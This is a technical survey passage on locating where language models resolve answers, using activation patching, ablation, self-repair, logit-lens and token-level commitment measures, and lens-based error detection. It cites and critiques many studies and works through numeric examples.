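The simplest improvement on attention entropy is to measure each head's attention weight on the answer-bearing tokens. For the France prompt, this is the weight on " France". When two candidates appear in the prompt, the measure is the weight on one minus the weight on the other. Using this difference, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that no DistilGPT-2 head favoured the right name.

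Attention to the relevant words can be nearly the same whether or not a model follows an instruction. In Rana's experiment with forbidden words, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

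**Weights scaled by value size** replace the attention weight a(i) with the length of the vector a(i) f(x(i)), as Kobayashi and colleagues propose. In a German-to-English translation model, these lengths matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone. Dividing the lengths by their sum gives a distribution whose entropy is less affected by sinks with short vectors. But length ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other would both count as large contributions.

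**Contribution to the answer margin** accounts for direction by applying the unembedding matrix to what a head adds and measuring how much this favours the answer over a rival. On the task with two names, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a peak contribution of 2.74 at layer 9 of GPT-2 but only 0.017 in DistilGPT-2. Average entropy did not reveal this difference. The measure covers only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that brings "France" to the last position for a later MLP to use may score close to zero, and finding it requires blocking its attention.

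## Testing whether the located layer does the work

Proxy scores and attention entropy cannot show that the output depends on the layer they identify. Testing that requires changing the model's internal state at that layer and checking whether the answer changes. The main method is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another.

### Activation patching step by step

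Patching needs two matched prompts and a margin measured the same way in every run. For "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", the margin can be the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". The rival token is fixed here, whereas the answer margin uses whichever token comes closest.

1. Run the France prompt, save the residual stream after every layer, and record the margin, A.
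2. Run the Italy prompt and record the same margin, B.
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the patched margin.

The recovered share is

(patched − B) / (A − B)

If A is +4, B is −4 and the patched margin is +2, the share is 6/8 = 0.75, so the patch has moved the output three quarters of the way from the Italy run to the France run. A share of 0 means the patch had no effect. The share is negative when the patch pushes the output further towards " Rome", and exceeds 1 when " Paris" ends up further ahead than in the France run.

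The share alone doesn't determine which answer the model gives. In the example, " Paris" now beats " Rome" by 2, but with A at +2 and B at −6, the same share of 0.75 would leave the two tied, so it helps to also report how often the output flips. The share also becomes unstable when A and B are close, because the formula divides by their small difference. The letter-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* keeps only pairs in which A exceeds B by more than 0.5.

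Probabilities distort the measured effects of the same patches. If " Paris" and " Rome" were the only candidates, margins of −4, −2, +2 and +4 would give " Paris" probabilities of 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98. Raising the margin from −4 to −2 recovers 25% of the margin but only 10% of the probability, while raising it to +2 recovers 75% of the margin and 90% of the probability. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold, like the zero margin here, and hides them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the answer.

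The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from the run with the right answer into the other run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the answer. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the state is necessary. Suppose either of two heads can supply "France" to the last position on its own. Copying one head's output from the France run into the Italy run may produce " Paris", but the reverse copy changes nothing because the other head still supplies "France". If both heads are required, copying one head's output into the Italy run does not produce " Paris", but the reverse copy disrupts the answer in the France run.

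### Mapping layers and positions

Making a full map means repeating the third step for every layer and position, which takes 160 patched runs per pair for a 32-layer model and a five-token prompt. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a first screening with gradients, which estimate many effects at once.

Two rows of the map are easy to predict. At " France", copying recovers everything before the first layer and nothing in the last layers, because by then the last position has already received the information. At " is", the reverse holds. The information moves in the layers where recovery falls in the first row and rises in the second.

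The causal onset can then be defined as the first layer where copying the last position's state recovers at least half of the margin, and where the same holds for every later layer. To compare it with the proxy-score onset, a researcher should use the same questions, answer tokens and layer numbering, and take the difference for each question before averaging. Either onset can come first, as the ten-layer example showed.

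The layers where a failure becomes visible can be far from the layers where patching best repairs it. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examines models that fail when a prompt changes slightly. In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, copying in states from the successful run repaired 73% of failures in the first third of the layers, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last third, although signs of failure inside the model became clear only in late layers. Random patches repaired 20.5%, so part of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

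Controls like that one are essential. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) replaces a state with itself, which should change nothing, and separately adds a random change the same size as the real patch. It also picks its layers on 128 questions and tests them on 512 others. A third useful control is to patch in a state from an unrelated question, which shows whether the patch transfers this particular answer or only something general, such as the output language.

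### What a successful patch carries

A successful patch may carry the answer, an intermediate fact such as the name of a country, or a pointer to the answer's position in the prompt. Multiple-choice questions are good for separating these possibilities because the researcher can change the order and labels of the options independently.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used both patching and the logit lens on three models. Their most detailed results are for Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI. They gave the model each question twice, reordering the options so that the right answer was A in one prompt and B in the other. They kept only questions the model answered correctly both times, and copied the last position's state from the B run into the A run.

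On a simple task where the prompt states the answer, patching at any layer before 24 left the prediction at A, while patching at layer 24 or later changed it to B. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where layers 22 and 23 had a small effect. Under the logit lens, the correct letter gained most at layers 26 and 29, two to five layers after the point where patching placed the choice.

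Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a few more layers must process the information before it becomes a high score for a letter. A single attention head accounts for the effect of patching layer 24. The attention blocks of layers 26, 27 and 29 then raise the right letter's score above the others, while the MLPs raise all four scores together.

In the first experiment, the second option was always labelled B, so a patch carrying either the position or the letter would have changed A to B. In a further test, the researchers patched from a prompt labelled A/B/C/D into one labelled 1/2/3/4, with the right option in the same place, and the key layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

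Unusual labels had a similar effect. With options labelled Q, Z, R and X, the lens first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels at layer 29. Patching from these prompts also became decisive only at that layer. The hard decision layer depends only on the ranking of letters, so it could likewise come after the layer where a model settles on an option.

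The choice may begin before the last position in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The probes could identify the winning option's position right after the last option, before "Answer: (" appeared in the prompt. Copying only the part of the state that the probe reads had almost no effect at that point, but it became effective at the final bracket, just before the model answers.

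This shows that the probe's directions don't control the letter at the earlier position, but the model may use the same information in other directions. In a related test, Wong and colleagues copied the complete states at the line breaks after the options. Copying each state to the option with the same text recovered at least 70% of the effect in both models.

### Removing, skipping and blocking

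Other interventions take something away. The most targeted removes one direction from the state. If w is a vector of length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

In the small model used earlier, the state after layer 12 is (8, 6), and the direction that separates " Paris" (2, 0) from " Lyon" (0, 2) is (0.71, −0.71). The state's component along this direction is 1.41, and removing that component leaves (7, 7), so the two cities tie. The lens at that layer shows a tie by design, so the informative result is the model's final output. If " Paris" still wins there after a removal at a middle layer, later layers may have written the answer again, or the state may have held it in a different direction.

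A milder version sets the component to its value in the other run instead of removing it. The Jacobian-lens vector swaps work similarly. In one of Wong and colleagues' tests on Llama, adjusting a single direction recovered 0.75 of the effect, but replacing the whole state recovered only 0.18. They attribute the lower recovery to a clash between the rest of the copied state and the new context.

Skipping a layer means setting its attention and MLP outputs to zero, so that h(ℓ) equals h(ℓ−1). This tests whether the model needs the layer, but later layers then receive a state unlike any from training. Substituting the layer's output from another prompt is usually safer. With either method, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the layer resolves the answer. The experiments that skipped layers with large entropy changes illustrate this. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in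 MambaVision* (2026) develops a control for image models that applies equally well here. The control is a change of the same size at the same position, but unrelated to what the block computed.

To block attention between two positions, a researcher sets the score from one to the other to minus infinity before the softmax. That weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. In the head that puts 0.96 on " France" and 0.01 on each of the other four tokens, those four rise to 0.25 each. The head loses the information from " France", but it also adds much more from tokens it had barely used. Blocking a different position with a similar weight helps to separate these two effects. Blocking several neighbouring layers at once, as Geva and colleagues did, is also better than blocking one, because another layer can otherwise copy the same information.

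### The letter-counting study

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) makes the strong claim that language models often encode the right letter count but their last layers suppress it. The researchers tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers about evenly.

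The evidence that the count is present comes from linear probes. At the last token of the word, they identified the count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, on words not used in training. At the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Some information therefore seems to be lost between these two tokens, before any suppression.

To find the suppression, the researchers took about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer, they used the logit lens to measure the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. They then attributed increases in this gap to individual blocks:

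| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 points | negligible |
| Attention of the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP of the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The study also reports that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its usual answer by about 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with the 9 and 8 points in the table.

The gap between the wrong answer and the right count is a poor measure of suppression. All these prompts end in a wrong answer, so the gap must be positive at the last layer. It is close to zero in the middle layers, where neither number has much probability, so it must rise somewhere after them even if no block lowers the right count's score. Showing suppression would require a fall in the right count's own logit relative to a fixed set of other numbers.

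The patching results are weak. The researchers changed the word, the letter or both, for example from "apple" to "ada", and copied states and block outputs between the two runs. No attention layer stood out, and most of the positive effects were below 5%. One head in Qwen lowered the recovered share by 10% to 15%, which the researchers take as support for suppression in the final layer. But they label the head's layer 32, which is not the final layer, since Qwen2.5-3B has 36. They also patched only prompts where the right count outscored the average of its two rivals in the clean run, so the patching results mostly cover prompts on which the model did relatively well, while the lens results cover only failures.

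A more direct test would remove the blamed MLP on the failed prompts and see whether the right count appears. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) includes such a test in its design for a different task, setting each block's output to zero and counting the block as a cause of the failure if the answer becomes correct. Letter counting would also need a control, because if Qwen answers "1" when the true count is 2 or 3, any disturbance that makes it choose randomly between 2 and 3 will be right half the time.

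The probes give good evidence that the count is decodable. It is plausible that particular late blocks suppress it, but this is largely untested. The same patterns appeared in the larger and instruction-tuned models, but this doesn't resolve the problem with the measure.

### Contribution and readability

A layer where the answer becomes readable need not be the layer that contributed most to it. Direct logit attribution measures contributions. Because the final state is a sum, each token's logit is a sum too, as Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, set out:

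z(v) = h(0) · u(v) + Σ A(ℓ) · u(v) + Σ M(ℓ) · u(v)

Here u(v) is the unembedding vector of token v. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which researchers usually handle by dividing every term by the scale of the final state.

In the small model, the state is (3, 4) after layer 8 and the last four layers add (5, 2). The final state's root mean square is 7.07. The first eight layers contribute (6 − 8)/7.07 = −0.28 to the lead of " Paris" over " Lyon", and the last four contribute (10 − 4)/7.07 = +0.85. These add up to the model's actual lead of 0.57.

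Comparing the logits of two tokens, as here, matters because some blocks raise every logit. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Olmo's layer 31 does this without affecting the probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to study grammar. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than its logit for "have". They also divide each attention block's contribution among the input words, and trace the difference mainly to "report", the word the verb must agree with.

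Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides probability instead of logits. The method starts from a baseline state, the average over all positions, and moves in a straight line from each chosen layer's state to the next. It integrates the gradient of the answer's probability along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, each integral equals the difference between its endpoints, so a layer's contribution is

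p(ℓ) − p(previous chosen layer)

Each layer's contribution is the change in probability from the previous layer, so the contributions add up to the final probability minus the baseline. For a logit-lens curve that starts from a baseline of 0 and runs 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.90, the contributions are 0.05, 0.15, −0.05 and 0.75, which sum to 0.90.

The formula also shows that, from the second chosen layer on, a contribution is just the difference between two points on the logit-lens probability curve, so IG-Lens adds no new information about the model. If the logit lens is wrong at a layer, IG-Lens assigns the resulting jump to the wrong place, even though the sum is still exact.

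The choice of layers also matters. In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, writes "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", and the chosen layers are 12 to 16. For "anoi", the second token of "Hanoi", layer 16 scores 0.59 and layer 15 scores 0.19. For "capital", layer 12 scores 0.96, but that score includes the contributions of the first eleven layers.

Neither method shows how a layer affects the answer through later layers, such as by fetching a fact for a later MLP to use. Nguyen acknowledges this limit and proposes testing whether removing the layer where IG-Lens places the onset hurts the answer more than removing other layers, but reports no results from this test.

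A direct contribution may not last, either. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families (all but GPT-2 and Phi), each layer tended to undo part of the previous layer's output, most clearly in the first two thirds of the model. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2 on average and as low as −0.4. A large positive contribution at layer 10 may therefore mean little if layer 11 cancels much of it, so the total over a few neighbouring layers is a safer measure.

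### Self-repair

Removing a layer can also give a misleading result, because later layers respond to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind: the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top token, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. At most layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least as much, since removing a layer could also disrupt later ones.

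In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. Across 1,209 factual prompts, such changes restored about 70% of the logit lost at the middle layers. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, so dropout can't explain this robustness.

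Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

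Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the final state, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the scale increases by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by 0.3 even if no other component changes its output.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) question whether "repair" is the right word, arguing that the compensating parts were already active before the removal. Suppose a component adds 5 to the answer's logit and a later neuron always subtracts 60% of what that component adds. The net effect is 5 − 3 = 2. Removing the component removes both terms, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 5. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, this counts as a repair of 3, although no backup has switched on.

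To test this, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal from one or two key neurons in steps while four models judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on would respond only once the signal had weakened past some point, while a standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the weakening. Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted those at two others fairly well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect. Rushing and Nanda's figure was much higher, at 30%, but the two studies measured different components on different tasks.

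This is good evidence for counterweights on that task, but weaker support for the authors' broader view that self-repair has a single explanation, because they selected neurons and directions whose output visibly concerns truth or falsity. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds more varied responses. Some backup heads contributed more when the researchers removed a set of retrieval heads, but hardly changed when the researchers cut only the direct input from those retrieval heads. Heads that suppress copied tokens did respond to that cut. The backup heads therefore seem to react to wider changes in the computation rather than to the loss of direct input from the retrieval heads.

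Under both explanations, a small drop after removing a layer doesn't show that the layer contributed nothing. Researchers can isolate the layer's direct effect by removing it while holding all later outputs at their original values, then remove it again with the later layers free to respond. They can also read the answer's score immediately after the removed layer and again at the end to see whether it recovers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN(2.5), skipping some layers caused a large immediate drop but hardly changed the final result, while damage from skipping early layers usually remained.

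### The least evidence for each claim

Each claim in the table concerns one layer, one position and a named answer token.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The answer is readable | A named decoder yields the answer there, and does so more often than on matched prompts with a different answer. |
| The answer is stable | The decoder yields it at that layer and every later one, checked for each question separately. |
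| The state is causally sufficient | Copying the state into matched runs makes the model give the answer, on questions not used to choose the layer. States from unrelated questions and random changes of the same size do so much less often. |
| The layer is necessary | Replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts makes the model lose the answer, and unrelated changes of the same size do much less damage. If the answer survives, the result is inconclusive until the researcher has measured how later layers respond. |

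## Answers reached through written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so 7 pens are left" and the model then writes "Answer: 7", an attention head can copy the 7 from a few tokens back. A logit-lens curve at the last position will still rise through the layers and give a resolution layer, but this is only the layer where the copied answer becomes readable. The model worked out the answer at an earlier token, while writing the reasoning or reading the question. Finding where it did so therefore requires searching across tokens as well as layers.

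Written reasoning can even override an answer the model could have given without it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested an early and a final training version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on addition. On ten problems, both versions were right when they answered directly, but the early version's written reasoning led it to a wrong sum. Dalton gave that reasoning to both versions and let them finish. The early version gave the same wrong answer on all ten problems, and the final version did so on seven.

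### Before the reasoning starts

A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so an answer that can be read from the question's tokens can't come from the reasoning that follows. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B 400 questions and instructed it to think step by step. For the 258 it answered correctly, they checked whether a lens ranked the answer first at any layer of any token before the reasoning.

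| Type of question | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The last column controls for searching so many layers and tokens. On the ordering puzzles, the right answer ranked first less often than a wrong one, so the model seems to need its written steps. On the other questions, the model often had the answer before writing its steps, but Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit the hidden states in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the model used that early answer.

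### Commitment over tokens

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measure the token at which a model's preference between two answers settles. At each token of the response, they compute the probability that the model would continue with certain phrases, such as "Verdict: yes". The score S of an answer is the logarithm of the total probability of its phrases, and the preference is

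δ = S(yes) − S(no)

If the phrases for "yes" have a total probability of 0.004 and those for "no" have 0.0005, δ is ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and "yes" has 89% of their combined probability. As with any closed set of answers, δ can be large even when the model is very unlikely to write any of these phrases at that point.

Three definitions follow:

- **Answer onset** is the first token at which a fixed text-matching rule can identify the answer in the response.
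- **Commitment time** is the first token before onset at which the eventual answer leads with δ at least 2 in size (88% of the shared probability) and then keeps the lead until onset.
- **Lead** is the number of tokens from commitment to onset.

Commitment time is a stability rule applied to tokens instead of layers. It uses the model's real output probabilities, so it needs no lens. Letting the model continue from each point would not work here because the model always picked its most likely token, so it would write the same text and reach the same answer every time.

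Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It answered by filling in five lines: two partial sums, the total, "parity = even or odd" and "Verdict: yes or no". Other versions of the task changed the wording, replaced yes/no with affirmative/negative, or asked whether one sum was larger than another. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

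| Task | Mean onset (token) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in the stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Different wording | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Affirmative/negative | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The lead is positive throughout, but this is weaker evidence of a hidden decision than it looks. The median lead in the basic version was 10 tokens, roughly the distance from the end of the "total" line to the verdict, so in a typical run the preference may settle only after the sum is written. The parity line also gives the answer in other words, which the matching rule does not count. If the rerun kept that line, a lead of 3.5 tokens could be little more than the distance from "even" to "yes".

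Some of the longest leads may come from a default preference. To detect commitment during generation, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple rule that stops once |δ| is at least 2 and recent values of δ have the same sign. On the three even-or-odd versions, it stopped almost immediately and predicted the final answer only 51% to 52% of the time. The model therefore begins with a strong preference that has little to do with the numbers. When this default matches the final answer and never flips, nearly the whole response counts as lead under the definition. On the larger-sum task, the rule predicted the final answer 95% of the time, perhaps because the model can often tell which sum is larger without calculating either.

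Zhang and colleagues also used linear regression to predict δ from the residual stream, and the predictions were best around layers 20 to 22 of 36. But when they shifted the state at layer 24 along a direction found this way, δ moved by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and no final answer changed in a small test.

They acknowledge several limits. They tested only questions with two possible answers, δ depends on the phrases chosen, and commitment time can be known only after the response is complete. The main runs used short templates and no random sampling. Commitment also concerns the answer the model will give, which may be wrong. On the larger-sum task, the model committed to eight wrong answers, on average 19 tokens before onset. A positive lead also doesn't show that the remaining text has no effect on the answer.

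### Cutting longer reasoning short

For free-form reasoning, researchers can cut the text after each sentence and make the model answer at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this on maths, logic and science questions, excluding those the models could answer without reasoning. They used a jump rule, placing commitment at the sentence with the largest rise in the model's confidence. Commitment came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

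Dalton found a different pattern on addition. The models could often give the right sum straight after the question, lost this ability after the first steps of reasoning, and regained it near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of runs had an answer that was right and stayed right at every later cut. Dalton points out that interrupting a calculation can make a model give a partial result even if its state still contains enough information for the full answer. A low score in the middle of the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the answer is missing from the model's state.

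### Layers at each step of the reasoning

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to every second layer at the end of each reasoning step and recorded the probability of the correct answer's token. They did this for nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks.

The probability was close to chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and often climbed sharply near the end. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise usually came in the last four layers or so. Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. The distilled version had a much stronger late rise than the original at 32 billion parameters, but the two were more alike at 7 billion.

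The rise in probability is measured by dividing the last layer's probability by the first layer's. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, this ratio reached 65,600 on maths problems but was below 1 on MMLU-Pro. The ratio is a poor measure of how late the rise occurs because it depends heavily on how close the first layer's probability is to zero. A final probability of 0.8 gives a ratio of 80 if the first layer's probability is 0.01, and 80,000 if it is 0.00001, regardless of where the rise occurs.

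Measuring at the end of a step creates a further problem. The next token usually starts another sentence, so the last layer should give the answer little probability even if the model has already worked it out. A late rise in that probability may mark the steps where the model is about to write the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes the signal that the model has worked out the answer from the signal that it is about to write it.

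Li and colleagues checked the logit lens against tuned lenses and Patchscopes. The tuned lenses agreed with it on at least 99.2% of steps about whether the model had the answer. However, each was trained on only 30 questions and may have stayed close to a logit lens. Patchscopes agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of steps, and nearly all the disagreements were steps where only Patchscopes found the answer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, although Patchscopes may have computed some of those answers itself.

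They also removed the answer token's direction from the state at four depths and let the model answer again. The table gives the percentage of questions whose answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse, for the six model-task combinations (out of twelve) with the largest effects. ProsQA questions require following links between made-up categories.

| Model and task | 50% depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% | Questions |
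|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% | 60 |
| Distilled 7B, ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, maths | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ProsQA | 15% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 20 |
| Distilled 32B, ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% | 20 |
| Distilled 32B, maths | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 |

The most effective depth depends on the task, even within the same model. In both 32-billion-parameter models, it was 50% on maths and 86% on ProsQA. The samples are small, since a result of 55% is 11 questions out of 20 and 30% is 6.

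Li and colleagues often did more than remove the state's component along the direction. They subtracted it 1, 3, 5 or 10 times over and reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. If the component is 2, subtracting it once leaves 0, but subtracting it ten times leaves −18. Some outputs became endless fragments of the answer word, which counts as a changed answer if the original was right. Without the same test on random directions, the 55% shows only that the model is sensitive to this change at that depth, not that it resolves the answer there.

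### A grid of positions and layers

These problems suggest a procedure that scores the answer at several points in the reasoning and at every layer.

1. Let the model write its reasoning and answer, and mark where the answer first appears in the text.
2. Cut the text after the question and after each sentence of the reasoning. Add the same ending at each cut, such as "The answer is", so that the next token should be the answer.
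3. Run each version and compute the answer margin at every layer, at the last position.
4. Repeat the final run with altered reasoning. Either change the stated result or insert reasoning of the same length from a question with a different answer.

The cut straight after the question is a control because it leaves out all the reasoning. The added ending gives the model a few more tokens to compute with, so the grid shows what the model can answer at each point, not only what its state already held.

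In this invented example, a 32-layer model is asked how many pens are left when a shop with three boxes of 4 pens sells 5. It writes: "Three boxes hold 12 pens. Selling 5 leaves 7. That is fewer than 12, so it makes sense." The grid shows the margin of " 7" over the highest-scoring other token.

| Layer | After the question | After "12 pens" | After "leaves 7" | After all the reasoning | Same, with "leaves 8" |
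|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5.0 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | −5.0 |
| 16 | −4.2 | −3.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | −4.4 |
| 24 | −3.6 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 | −6.0 |
| 32 | −2.9 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 9.4 | −7.5 |

In the column for the complete reasoning, " 7" leads by layer 16, mostly because the model copies it from the text. In the last column, where the text says 8, " 7" never leads. The column for the complete reasoning is therefore misleading on its own about where the model resolves the answer. The column after "12 pens" is more informative because " 7" takes the lead between layers 24 and 32, before the text contains it, so the model can already do the subtraction at that point. Patching the state there would test whether the answer depends on it.

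If " 7" instead led both after the question and with "leaves 8", the model would be relying more on the question than on its own text. If " 7" led after the question but " 8" led in the last column, the model could answer without the reasoning but followed the text anyway, as in Dalton's ten problems.

Altering the text of a step is most useful when a researcher suspects that the step contributes nothing. Li and colleagues replaced steps at which the answer's probability had stopped changing with text of equal length from other questions. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a neighbouring or random step. On one logic benchmark, though, it fell by 8.8 points, so a model may still be using the text after the answer's probability stops changing.

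When combining grids from many questions, aligning them by events works better than aligning them by token number. A model may state the answer in its second sentence on one question and in its twentieth on another, so averaging over the tenth sentence would mix cases where the model is still calculating with cases where it is copying an answer it has already written. Averaging over the last cut before the answer appears keeps the columns comparable.

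## Predicting wrong answers from layer scores

Layer curves can help predict whether an answer is wrong, as well as locate where the model resolved it. A researcher computes the curves for thousands of questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a classifier to flag likely errors. The classifier can work even if nobody knows where the model resolved the answer, so its success is weak evidence about where that happened.

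The usual measure of success is AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

### Lens features from every layer

*LLM Microscope* applies the logit lens to six models as they answer questions from MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. It records four features at each layer and token position:

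- **Entropy** of the lens's distribution.
- **Rank** of the token that the model finally output.
- **Top-p presence**, which is whether that token belongs to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (0.5, 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99).
- **Cross-entropy**, the negative log probability of that token.

None of these requires the right answer, so the detector could run on new questions. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate forest on each layer's raw hidden state at the first answer token and reported the best layer. The table gives the AUROC.

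| Model | TriviaQA, lens | TriviaQA, hidden state | MMLU, lens | MMLU, hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.790 | 0.647 | 0.798 | 0.740 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.847 | 0.631 | 0.771 | 0.684 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.835 | 0.647 | 0.767 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.747 | 0.616 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.939 | 0.728 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.812 | 0.735 | 0.711 | 0.733 |

The lens features have the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, although the two methods split the cases evenly on accuracy. The comparison favors the lens features, because their classifier uses every layer while the hidden-state classifier uses only one. Random forests also choose each split using one number, which suits a modest set of informative features better than thousands of numbers that matter mainly in combination. The lens features are computed from the hidden states, so they can't contain any information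 about a question that those states lack.

Tuned lenses, available for the three Llama models, gave an AUROC 0.001 to 0.028 lower than the logit lens. Their correction can move an onset by many layers, but it did not improve error detection.

On TriviaQA the lens classifier was right 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 57% to 74% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Gemma the gain was only from 74% to 77%. Asking the models to rate their own confidence worked badly on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.63, but on TriviaQA two models came close to the lens. Llama-3-8B's ratings of answers it had just given reached 0.783, compared with 0.790 for the lens, and Gemma-2-9B's ratings before it answered reached 0.742, compared with 0.747.

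### Separate entropies for attention and the MLP

*TriLens* uses only entropy, computed at each layer for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. A small neural network takes these values as input, 84 for the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B and 126 for the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. Across three models and four question-answering benchmarks, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94, and it had the best result in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where a classifier on hidden states reached 0.830 and *TriLens* reached 0.810.

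Averaged over the 12 cases, the parts contribute as follows:

| Entropies used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 0.868 |
| Residual stream and MLP | 0.893 |
| Residual stream and attention | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.909 |

Most of the signal is in the residual stream, and each block adds a little. Once the entropies were included, adding a direct measure of the disagreement between the attention and MLP distributions changed the AUROC by at most 0.006, even though *TriLens* was motivated by the idea that attention and the MLP favour different tokens when a model makes something up.

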